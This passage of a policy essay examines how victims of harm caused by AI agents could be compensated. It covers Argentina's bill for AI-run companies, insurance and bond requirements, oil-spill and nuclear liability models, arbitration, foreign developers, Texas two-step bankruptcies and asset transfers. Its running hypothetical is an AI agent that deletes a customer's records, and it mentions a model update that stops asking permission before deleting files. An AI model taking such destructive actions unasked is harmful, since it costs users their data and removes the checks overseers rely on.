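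The bill also offers a more autonomous format based on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. The criticism about disclosure applies less to this format because its members must identify themselves before acquiring a stake. Stanciuc reports that it also requires a human legal representative and a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The promoter's liability ends once the company is properly registered. If the company's agent deleted a customer's records a year later, the customer could generally collect only from the company, unless a human administrator had broken the law or abused their powers. The owners would not have to cover any shortfall, since Il Sole 24 Ore's *Argentina, nella riforma Milei società gestite dall’AI con responsabilità limitata* (2026) describes the AI-run companies as having limited liability.

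The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. He also points out, according to an opinion piece in the Buenos Aires Times (2026), that no prison can hold a non-human executive. Arbel and his co-authors reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration at least provides a legal record of who they are and what they own. But they acknowledge that Argentina's bill does not require the kind of registration they have in mind.

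Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June. He said there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Even if he is right, a victim can collect only as much as the company owns. The hearing ended without a committee report, and critics raised concerns about liability, state control and money laundering (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

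*Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reports that the government decided in August to change the bill, mainly the part on automated companies. Experts interviewed in September for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still called the plan a leap into the void. The bill had not become law by 2 October, when Abel wrote about it in *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026), and there is no known vote since.

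### How much insurance would change the operator's mind

A legislature could leave company law alone and require operators to insure. In the invented case, backups costing $100,000 a year would remove the 1% yearly risk of the $40m loss. Suppose the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected payout, and nothing once it has checked the backups. Without backups, $10m of cover would cost the operator 1% of $10m, or $100,000 a year, the same as the backups.

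The operator also risks its own $0.5m if the loss exceeds the cover, which adds $5,000 to its expected yearly cost. This puts the break-even point at $9.5m of cover, so at $10m the operator is slightly better off buying the backups.

| Required cover | Yearly cost without backups | Yearly cost with backups | Would the operator buy them? | Unpaid if a $40m loss happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
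| None | $5,000 | $100,000 | No | $39.5m |
| $1m | $15,000 | $100,000 | No | $38.5m |
| $5m | $55,000 | $100,000 | No | $34.5m |
| $10m | $105,000 | $100,000 | Yes | $29.5m |
| $40m | $400,000 | $100,000 | Yes | $0 |

About $10m of cover is therefore enough to give the operator a reason to prevent this accident, but far too little to pay for it. The minimum equals the yearly cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in risk, so if the backups only halved the risk, the operator would need $20m of cover before it bought them. A legislator who picks a single figure for every operator will set it too low for some and too high for others.

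Some operators would stop offering the service. An operator that earns $50,000 a year from running the agent unprotected can't pay $100,000 for either insurance or backups unless it raises its prices. Ending the service is a good result if customers don't value it enough to pay for running it safely.

### When the insurer can't see the precaution

All of this assumes that the insurer can check the backups. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless operators the same premium. With $10m of cover, buying the backups would then save the operator only the $5,000 risk to its own assets. With $40m of cover, it would save nothing. The insurance would pay the victim without making the accident less likely. Shavell warned in 2005 that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers can't check whether operators do so.

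Pricing by risk seems to reduce accidents where insurers can inspect what they cover. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied underground fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois. Michigan closed its public compensation fund, so tank owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Illinois kept its fund. Leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20% relative to Illinois.

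An insurer can inspect an AI operator's backups much as it would inspect a fuel tank. It would have more trouble checking whether a model still gets permission before deleting files, because the next update could change that behavior. Insurers could require tests after every update, but these might be expensive for small operators.

### Capital and bonds

A minimum capital rule avoids this problem because the operator's own money is at stake. An operator with $10m of its own would have a reason to buy the backups even if nobody inspected them. But if keeping $10m available cost 5% a year, the operator would pay $500,000 a year, five times the insurance premium. The rule would exclude many small firms, including careful ones.

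The money also has to stay in the company. A GmbH, the usual type of private company in Germany, needs €25,000 of capital, but its managers can spend that on the business. A capital rule for AI operators would have to make them keep the money in reserve, and someone would have to check that they did.

With a surety bond, a financial firm promises to pay victims up to a fixed amount and then claims the money back from the operator. That gives the firm a reason to investigate the operator first and refuse bad risks. Texas began requiring bonds from all its oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. The economist Judson Boomhower found that about 6% of producers left the industry almost immediately, and that they tended to have poor environmental records. The smaller firms that stayed produced somewhat less oil, and pollution and well abandonment declined. This is encouraging for AI, although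 agents are harder for a state to count than oil wells.

California already requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to show that they could pay $5m in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds.

Inflation erodes fixed amounts unless somebody updates them. The taxi that hit John Walkovszky in 1962 carried $10,000 of cover, which is more than $100,000 in today's money, yet New York now requires ordinary drivers to carry only $25,000 for an injury to one person. This history suggests that Judge Fuld was too optimistic in expecting the legislature to correct an inadequate minimum.

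### What insurers will cover

A requirement to insure works only if somebody sells the insurance. Many ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so their coverage of it is open to dispute. Insurers have begun to exclude it explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a much broader AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy.

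Other insurers are willing to cover AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up that tests AI systems, began selling cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Both have a reason to check their customers' precautions, which the $10m calculation requires. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300m of cover for AI risks in 2025, though people familiar with the policy disagreed about the figure.

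Insurers worry most about many losses at once. They can usually cover house fires because a fire in one city does not start one in another, but a faulty model update could reach every operator at once. Suppose 5,000 operators each pay $100,000 a year for $10m of cover, so insurers collect $500m a year. If one update makes all 5,000 operators' agents delete their customers' backups, the insurers owe up to $50bn, or a hundred years of premiums. They would have to charge more than the average claims they expect to pay, so that they hold enough money for such an event, or exclude it from the policy.

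### Oil tankers

Shipping companies often own each tanker through a separate company, so victims of an oil spill face the same problem as Walkovszky. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Under the Act, a large vessel can't use American ports without a Coast Guard certificate proving that someone can pay for a spill up to the legal limit. For large tankers, that limit was originally $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of the ship's volume, with a minimum of $10m. The limit has since more than doubled.

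The requirement applies to each ship, so an owner gains nothing by dividing a fleet among more companies. A rule for AI could require cover for each deployed agent or for each customer account. The registry in the A-corp proposal could then suspend an agent's credentials when its insurance lapsed. Under the oil statute, victims can also claim directly from the guarantor, so the shipowner's bankruptcy does not leave them unpaid.

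The clubs through which shipowners insure one another refused to act as guarantors, partly because they did not want victims to sue them directly. Specialist companies took on the business before the rule began to apply to tankers at the end of 1994, and the tankers continued to operate. That today's insurers are reluctant to cover AI operators is therefore weak evidence that nobody would do so if the law created the demand.

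The limit still leaves large losses uncovered. At the original rate, a tanker of 100,000 gross tons needed $120m of cover, while Exxon spent about $2bn cleaning up after the *Exxon Valdez*. Congress set up a fund, mostly financed by a tax on oil, that could pay up to $1bn more per spill. A similar tax on computing power could fund compensation for people harmed by AI, but a flat tax would not reward safer developers.

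### Nuclear plants

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents too large for any one company to pay for. The owner of each large American nuclear plant must buy $500m of insurance for the site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166m per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16bn. The Act caps liability at that level, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation if that is not enough.

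This cover pays for the accident whichever company is legally responsible, including the reactor's designer or a parts supplier. Under such a rule, the customer in the invented case could be paid in full from one $40m policy on the agent, without having to work out whether the developer, the fine-tuner, the host or the operator could pay. One policy should also cost less than four overlapping ones.

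The shared second layer gives each plant owner a reason to care how the others behave. A similar pool would be harder to build for AI, because only a few companies train the most advanced models. If ten developers each promised $1bn, the pool would total $10bn, a fifth of what the faulty update in the earlier example would cost. Developers would probably ask for a cap on liability in return, as the nuclear industry did, and a cap weakens the incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

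The second layer also depends on whether owners can pay. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office reported that limited liability companies owned 31 of the 103 nuclear plants then operating, and that many of those companies were subsidiaries of large energy groups. If an AI pool relied on promises from subsidiaries like the developer, which has $1m, the parent would need to guarantee the payment or the subsidiary would need to deposit the money in advance.

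## How well can these rules be enforced?

In the hypothetical case, a promise of payment from the developer's parent company would help the customer only if the customer could find the parent, prove the claim, get the parent into court and collect before the money was moved elsewhere. A company that wants to avoid paying has a chance to do so at each step.

### Finding the owner

A company's beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls it, whether directly or through other companies. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The rule initially covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In 2025 the Treasury exempted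 American companies, leaving about 20,000 foreign ones subject to the rule.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business* (2026) announced in August that the reporting exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already filed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement a burden on law-abiding owners. The statute remains in force, so a later administration could restore the requirement, but it would have to collect the information again.

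Only government agencies and some banks could ever search this database, so the change mainly hurts investigators, not the customer, who never had access. A victim who knows the name of an operator's company can still sue it and demand the owner's name from the company or its bank. Banks must still ask who owns a company when it opens an account, although Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN has to revise that rule too. Britain lets anyone look up who holds more than a quarter of a company's shares. The EU's Court of Justice struck down unrestricted public access in 2022 because it intruded too far on owners' privacy.

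Arbel and colleagues cite the American reporting law as a parallel to their proposal for tying AI agents to human owners. The law's fate suggests that an A-corp registry would need political support for years after it was created.

Knowing who owns a group doesn't reveal which of its companies has the money. In *Transparency in Corporate Groups*, Westbrook (2018) points out that executives can move huge sums between subsidiaries by email, with little or no notice to creditors. When the casino group Caesars did this before its largest subsidiary went bankrupt, a court-appointed examiner needed 1,787 pages to explain some fifteen transactions. He concluded that creditors were entitled to recover billions of dollars.

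Westbrook would make corporate groups disclose their structure and which company holds which assets. If a group failed to do so, or ignored its own divisions, a bankruptcy court would treat it as a single company. Australia already gives larger groups a similar choice between publishing accounts for each subsidiary and having the companies guarantee each other's debts. Westbrook limits his argument to commercial disputes, where a lender can read the disclosures before lending. Accurately disclosing that the developer has only $1m would not help a customer who had already lost $40m.

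### Getting the records

American courts give plaintiffs unusually wide access to a defendant's files through discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. But the plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss first, which requires alleging specific facts about what the company did wrong. A customer suing an AI developer may need the developer's test results to allege those facts before it has the right to demand them.

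A well-funded plaintiff can get a great deal of evidence. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. In November, when the case was almost two years old, she ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Judges weigh the cost of a search against the amount at stake, so someone who lost $40,000 can expect far less evidence than someone who lost $40m.

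Companies can try to keep an investigation secret by having their lawyers commission it, since communications made to obtain legal advice are usually confidential, but this doesn't always work. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to disclose a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. An AI company that routinely investigates incidents would have the same difficulty. Public officials can demand records before suing, but the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI gave him little of substance.

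### Terms that keep users out of court

Many companies require their users to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing with no jury, limited access to documents and almost no right of appeal. OpenAI's consumer terms have required this of Americans who don't opt out within 30 days. Such terms often also ban class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free, the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrides state rules against these bans.

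Suppose a faulty agent costs 10,000 users $300 each. A class action could recover $3m, but few lawyers would take a single $300 claim. When a company's terms require individual arbitration, users can sometimes put pressure on it by filing thousands of claims at once. If all 10,000 users file and the company owes $1,500 in fees for each claim, it faces a $15m bill before anyone has heard the evidence. Some companies now require arbitrators to handle such claims in batches, which weakens this tactic.

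An arbitration clause doesn't bind someone who never accepted it. But the customer in the invented case signed a contract with the operator, and the developer might try to rely on an arbitration clause in that contract. State law sometimes allows this, mainly when the claim depends on the contract's terms. A claim that the developer tested its model carelessly should not depend on those terms.

States can't solve the problem by banning arbitration for AI claims, because federal law would override the ban. Congress could let people take these claims to court despite an arbitration clause they had signed earlier, as it did in 2022 for people who allege sexual harassment or assault.

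### Developers abroad

Suppose the operator ran a Chinese laboratory's open-weight model on its own computers, and the customer wants to sue the laboratory in the United States. A state's courts can hear the claim only if the laboratory deliberately sought business there. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company's machine cut off four of a New Jersey worker's fingers. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company in New Jersey, because it sold its machines through an American distributor without targeting the state. Ford lost a similar argument in 2021, because it advertised, sold and serviced the models involved in the states where the crashes happened.

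A lab that sells subscriptions to Americans is in much the same position as Ford. A lab that only uploads weights to a website open worldwide is closer to the English company, though it could have expected Americans to download them. There is no known ruling on this.

China doesn't accept foreign legal papers by post, so the customer would have to send them through a government office and perhaps wait many months. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official permission. If the laboratory ignored the case, the customer could win by default but would still have to collect the money. No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, though they sometimes do. In 2017, a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment over a sale of shares. A large award against a leading AI laboratory would be much harder to enforce.

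The customer's best hope would be to seize assets outside China, such as fees that an American host owes the laboratory. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has a large international cloud business, but a small laboratory that gives its weights away may have nothing abroad to seize. EU law lets some victims sue an importer instead, but there may be no importer if the operator downloads the model directly.

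Barring a foreign company from the American market can sometimes make it comply when a judgment cannot. In the 2000s Chinese drywall gave off sulphurous gases that corroded the wiring in thousands of American homes. One manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, stopped taking part in the litigation after losing. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it and its affiliates from doing business in the United States until it rejoined the case. It did so the following year, and in 2019 it agreed to a $248m settlement. The ban worked because the group wanted American sales, and it would have much less force against an AI laboratory that earns nothing there.

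### The Texas two-step

A defendant that is easy to find can still separate its assets from the lawsuits against it. In a "Texas two-step", a solvent company uses a Texas statute to divide itself into one company that holds the business and another that is liable for the legal claims. The second company then files for bankruptcy, which automatically halts the lawsuits against it.

Johnson & Johnson tried this after more than 38,000 people had sued its consumer subsidiary, mostly alleging that talc in its baby powder had given them cancer. Verdicts, settlements and legal fees had already cost about $4.5bn. The Congressional Research Service's *Third Circuit Dismisses Johnson & Johnson Bankruptcy and Novel Mass-Tort Approach* (2023) describes the steps:

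1. The consumer subsidiary merged into a Texas company called Chenango Zero.
2. Chenango Zero split in two. Chenango Two received the business, and Chenango One received nearly all the talc claims.
3. Chenango One moved to North Carolina and became LTL Management.
4. Within days, LTL filed for bankruptcy.

Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer company had promised to fund LTL's talc payments up to the consumer business's value, which was at least $61.5bn, so LTL was not an empty shell. The group's gain was mainly procedural. A bankruptcy judge temporarily halted talc claims against hundreds of other companies and people, though none of them was bankrupt. If the plan had succeeded, a single trust would have paid the claims, and the group would no longer have faced repeated jury trials.

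In January 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the case dismissed because LTL was not in financial distress. The judges described the funding promise as "not unlike an ATM disguised as a contract" (quoted in Reorg, 2023). They acknowledged the irony that the more money a parent promises its subsidiary, the less able the subsidiary is to use bankruptcy.

A second attempt failed on the same ground. In the third, Johnson & Johnson put a new subsidiary, Red River Talc, into bankruptcy in Texas and offered about $9bn to settle more than 90,000 claims. The plan needed votes from 75% of claimants. Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains why Judge Christopher Lopez rejected it. Some law firms had voted without their clients' authority, and somebody had improperly changed thousands of votes from no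 to yes. The plan would also have protected more than 700 companies and people who were not bankrupt. In a 2024 case about the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court had ruled that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot cancel claims against such parties without the victims' consent.

Johnson & Johnson then returned to the ordinary courts. In December 2025 a Baltimore jury awarded one woman about $1.56bn (Bloomberg Law, *J&J Talc Jury Awards $1.56 Billion to Asbestos Cancer Victim*, 2025). But the other claimants did not necessarily gain from the bankruptcy plan's failure. In July, Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a proposed $5.5bn settlement of about 76,000 ovarian cancer claims. It is conditional on the participation of claimants with at least 95% of those claims. The settlement averages roughly $72,000 per claim, compared with up to $100,000 under the rejected plan. The claimants'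 position had weakened shortly before the announcement, when their lawyers withdrew the experts who were to testify that talc had caused particular women's cancers.

The manoeuvre has worked better in North Carolina, where another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, makes bankruptcies harder to dismiss. Georgia-Pacific put its asbestos claims into a subsidiary called Bestwall in 2017. The Fourth Circuit's judges voted 8 to 6 against rehearing Bestwall's bankruptcy case, according to Mondaq's *US Supreme Court Asked to Review Bestwall’s Texas Two-Step*. The Supreme Court declined to review it in June 2026, when the bankruptcy was nearly nine years old, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit ‘Two-Step’ Bankruptcy* (2026) reports.

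A defendant gains from delay even if it eventually pays in full. If the customer in the invented case received its $40m nine years late and without interest, that money would be worth about $26m at an interest rate of 5%. Victims may have no remedy for the lost time. Mealey's *J&J Bankruptcy Delays Don't Give Talc Plaintiffs Standing, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed talc plaintiffs' suit over delays caused by Johnson & Johnson's bankruptcies.

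### Transfers that a court can undo

A company that gives away its assets to avoid paying creditors has made a fraudulent transfer, and a court can order the recipient to return the assets or pay their value. The creditor doesn't always have to prove fraud. According to Freeman Law's *Fraudulent Transfers Under Texas Law*, the creditor can show either that the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud creditors, or that it received too little in return and was in a weak financial position, for instance because it could not pay its debts afterwards.

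Suppose the developer in the invented case had also owned model weights worth $60m and had sold them to a sister company for $5m a month after the deletion. It would then have $6m but owe $40m, so the customer would have a strong case for recovering the other $34m from the sister company.

The customer's case would be much weaker if the developer had sold the weights three years before the deletion, when it had no large debts. The customer would have to show that the developer kept unreasonably few assets for the risks of its business, or that it was trying to avoid future claims. If the sale had happened five years before the deletion, the customer would probably be too late. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas has explained that Texas law generally allows four years and the federal Bankruptcy Code only two. The time runs from the transfer, not from the harm. This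 law also poses little risk to a group that keeps its developer poor from the start.

Model weights raise a further problem because they are easy to copy. The developer could give its sister company a free copy and keep the original. The original would then lose its value as customers moved to the sister company. A court would have to decide whether the developer had parted with an asset at all.

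In a Texas two-step, the dispute is over whether the funding promise makes up for the lost business. CertainTeed, which makes building materials, put its asbestos claims into a company called DBMP in 2019. DBMP's creditors argue that it received only an "IOU", and that the law doesn't count an unperformed promise of support as value. CertainTeed's lawyers reply that this exception concerns promises such as caring for a sick grandmother, and that the company's promise is an enforceable contract with no upper limit. Neifeld's *Critical Texas Two-Step Valuation Question in DBMP Fraudulent Transfer Suit Under Advisement* sets out both arguments. ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value* reports that the judge has since ruled, more than six years into the bankruptcy, that such a promise can count as value but that deciding whether the transfer was fraudulent requires a trial.

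### Deals that leave the company behind

A large company can take over most of an AI start-up without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650m, mainly to license its models. Inflection continued as a separate company. Google's deal with Character.AI later that year was similar.

Successor liability makes a buyer pay the seller's debts, but staff-and-licence deals avoid most of the usual grounds for it. The start-up keeps its name, its shareholders and its old contracts, and its investors receive cash rather than shares in the buyer. The California rule that made a ladder manufacturer's successor liable might help a victim if the buyer kept selling the same chatbot and the deal left the start-up unable to pay. It would help much less if the buyer put the engineers to work on its own product.

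Suppose a start-up receives $650m in such a deal, pays $600m to its investors and keeps $50m. A year later, copies of its old model cause $200m of harm. If the start-up faced no large claims when it paid the investors, the victims probably cannot recover the remaining $150m from those investors. The buyer may also have hired all the engineers who could have fixed the model.

Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in 2024, but cleared it. A legislature could also treat such deals as mergers for liability, making the buyer liable, or it could require the start-up to set money aside for future claims before paying its investors. The main argument against making the buyer liable is that engineers are free to change jobs, and a struggling start-up may find no other buyer for its technology. Setting money aside would leave the engineers free to move,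 and it would cost the investors little if the claims never came.

### Private suits and public enforcement

Public officials can get around several of these obstacles. They can issue subpoenas before suing, and they are not bound by the terms users accept. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency seek compensation for an employee who had agreed to arbitration. Bankruptcy does not stop a state from suing to enforce its safety laws, although the state generally can't collect a fine outside the bankruptcy case.

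A private suit is usually the only way for a victim to be paid, since penalties normally go to the government. It also doesn't depend on an official's priorities or staff. But it can be very slow, as the BHP claimants' wait of more than eleven years shows, and it usually starts after the harm. A court order to change a testing environment could prevent the next accident, whoever asks for it.

Officials can also fail to stop a company from paying out money it may later owe. Texas sued Kenvue, which took over Johnson & Johnson's consumer business, over its marketing of the painkiller Tylenol. According to the Texas Tribune, the state invoked a law that stops companies close to insolvency from paying shareholders money that creditors may need, but the judge declined to block a dividend of nearly $400m.

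Regulators have more power over a foreign developer that wants customers. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them privately.

A government could instead forbid hosts to offer a model unless a company with enough local assets accepted liability for it. A Chinese laboratory would then have to post a bond, find a local partner or lose the hosted market. Some hosts would drop small laboratories' models, including safe ones, and customers would pay more. Suppliers of computing power could also help identify operators. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Neither measure would affect an operator that runs a model on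 its own machines.

### Scoring the proposals

The table scores how far each proposal would help to overcome these obstacles. A score of 2 means the proposal would remove most of the obstacle, 1 that it would help in some cases, and 0 that it would do little. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a single obstacle can defeat a claim. The insurance row assumes that victims can claim directly from the insurer, as they can under the American oil-spill law.

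| Proposal | Finding the owner | Getting evidence | Arbitration terms | Foreign defendants | Moved assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | 1: developer is often known, even if the operator isn't | 1: no need to prove carelessness, but victim must still link the model to the harm | 0: users remain bound | 0: judgment is no easier to collect abroad | 0: group can still keep the developer poor |
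| Liability based on control | 0: victim must discover who had control | 0: proof depends on internal records | 0: users remain bound | 1: may reach a local operator or host | 1: may reach a parent that had control |
| Proportionate shareholder liability | 0: victim must trace every shareholder | 0: victim must first prove the company liable | 0: users remain bound | 0: shares may pass to investors abroad | 2: owners must cover what the company can't pay |
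| A-corp registration | 2: registry names the owners, if officials check them | 1: credentials show which company acted, but not why | 0: does not change contracts | 1: websites can refuse unregistered agents | 0: owners keep limited liability |
| Compulsory insurance | 1: victim can go to the insurer, if the agent's policy is traceable | 1: insurer can require logs, but victim must still prove the claim | 1: law could exempt claims against insurers | 1: a local insurer can pay, but hidden operators won't buy cover | 2: the group can't move the insurer's money |
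| Regulation of the developing company | 1: regulator can demand details of the group | 2: regulator can inspect before any harm occurs | 2: users' terms don't bind the government | 1: regulator can close the market but can't recall weights | 1: bankruptcy doesn't stop safety orders, but victims get no money |
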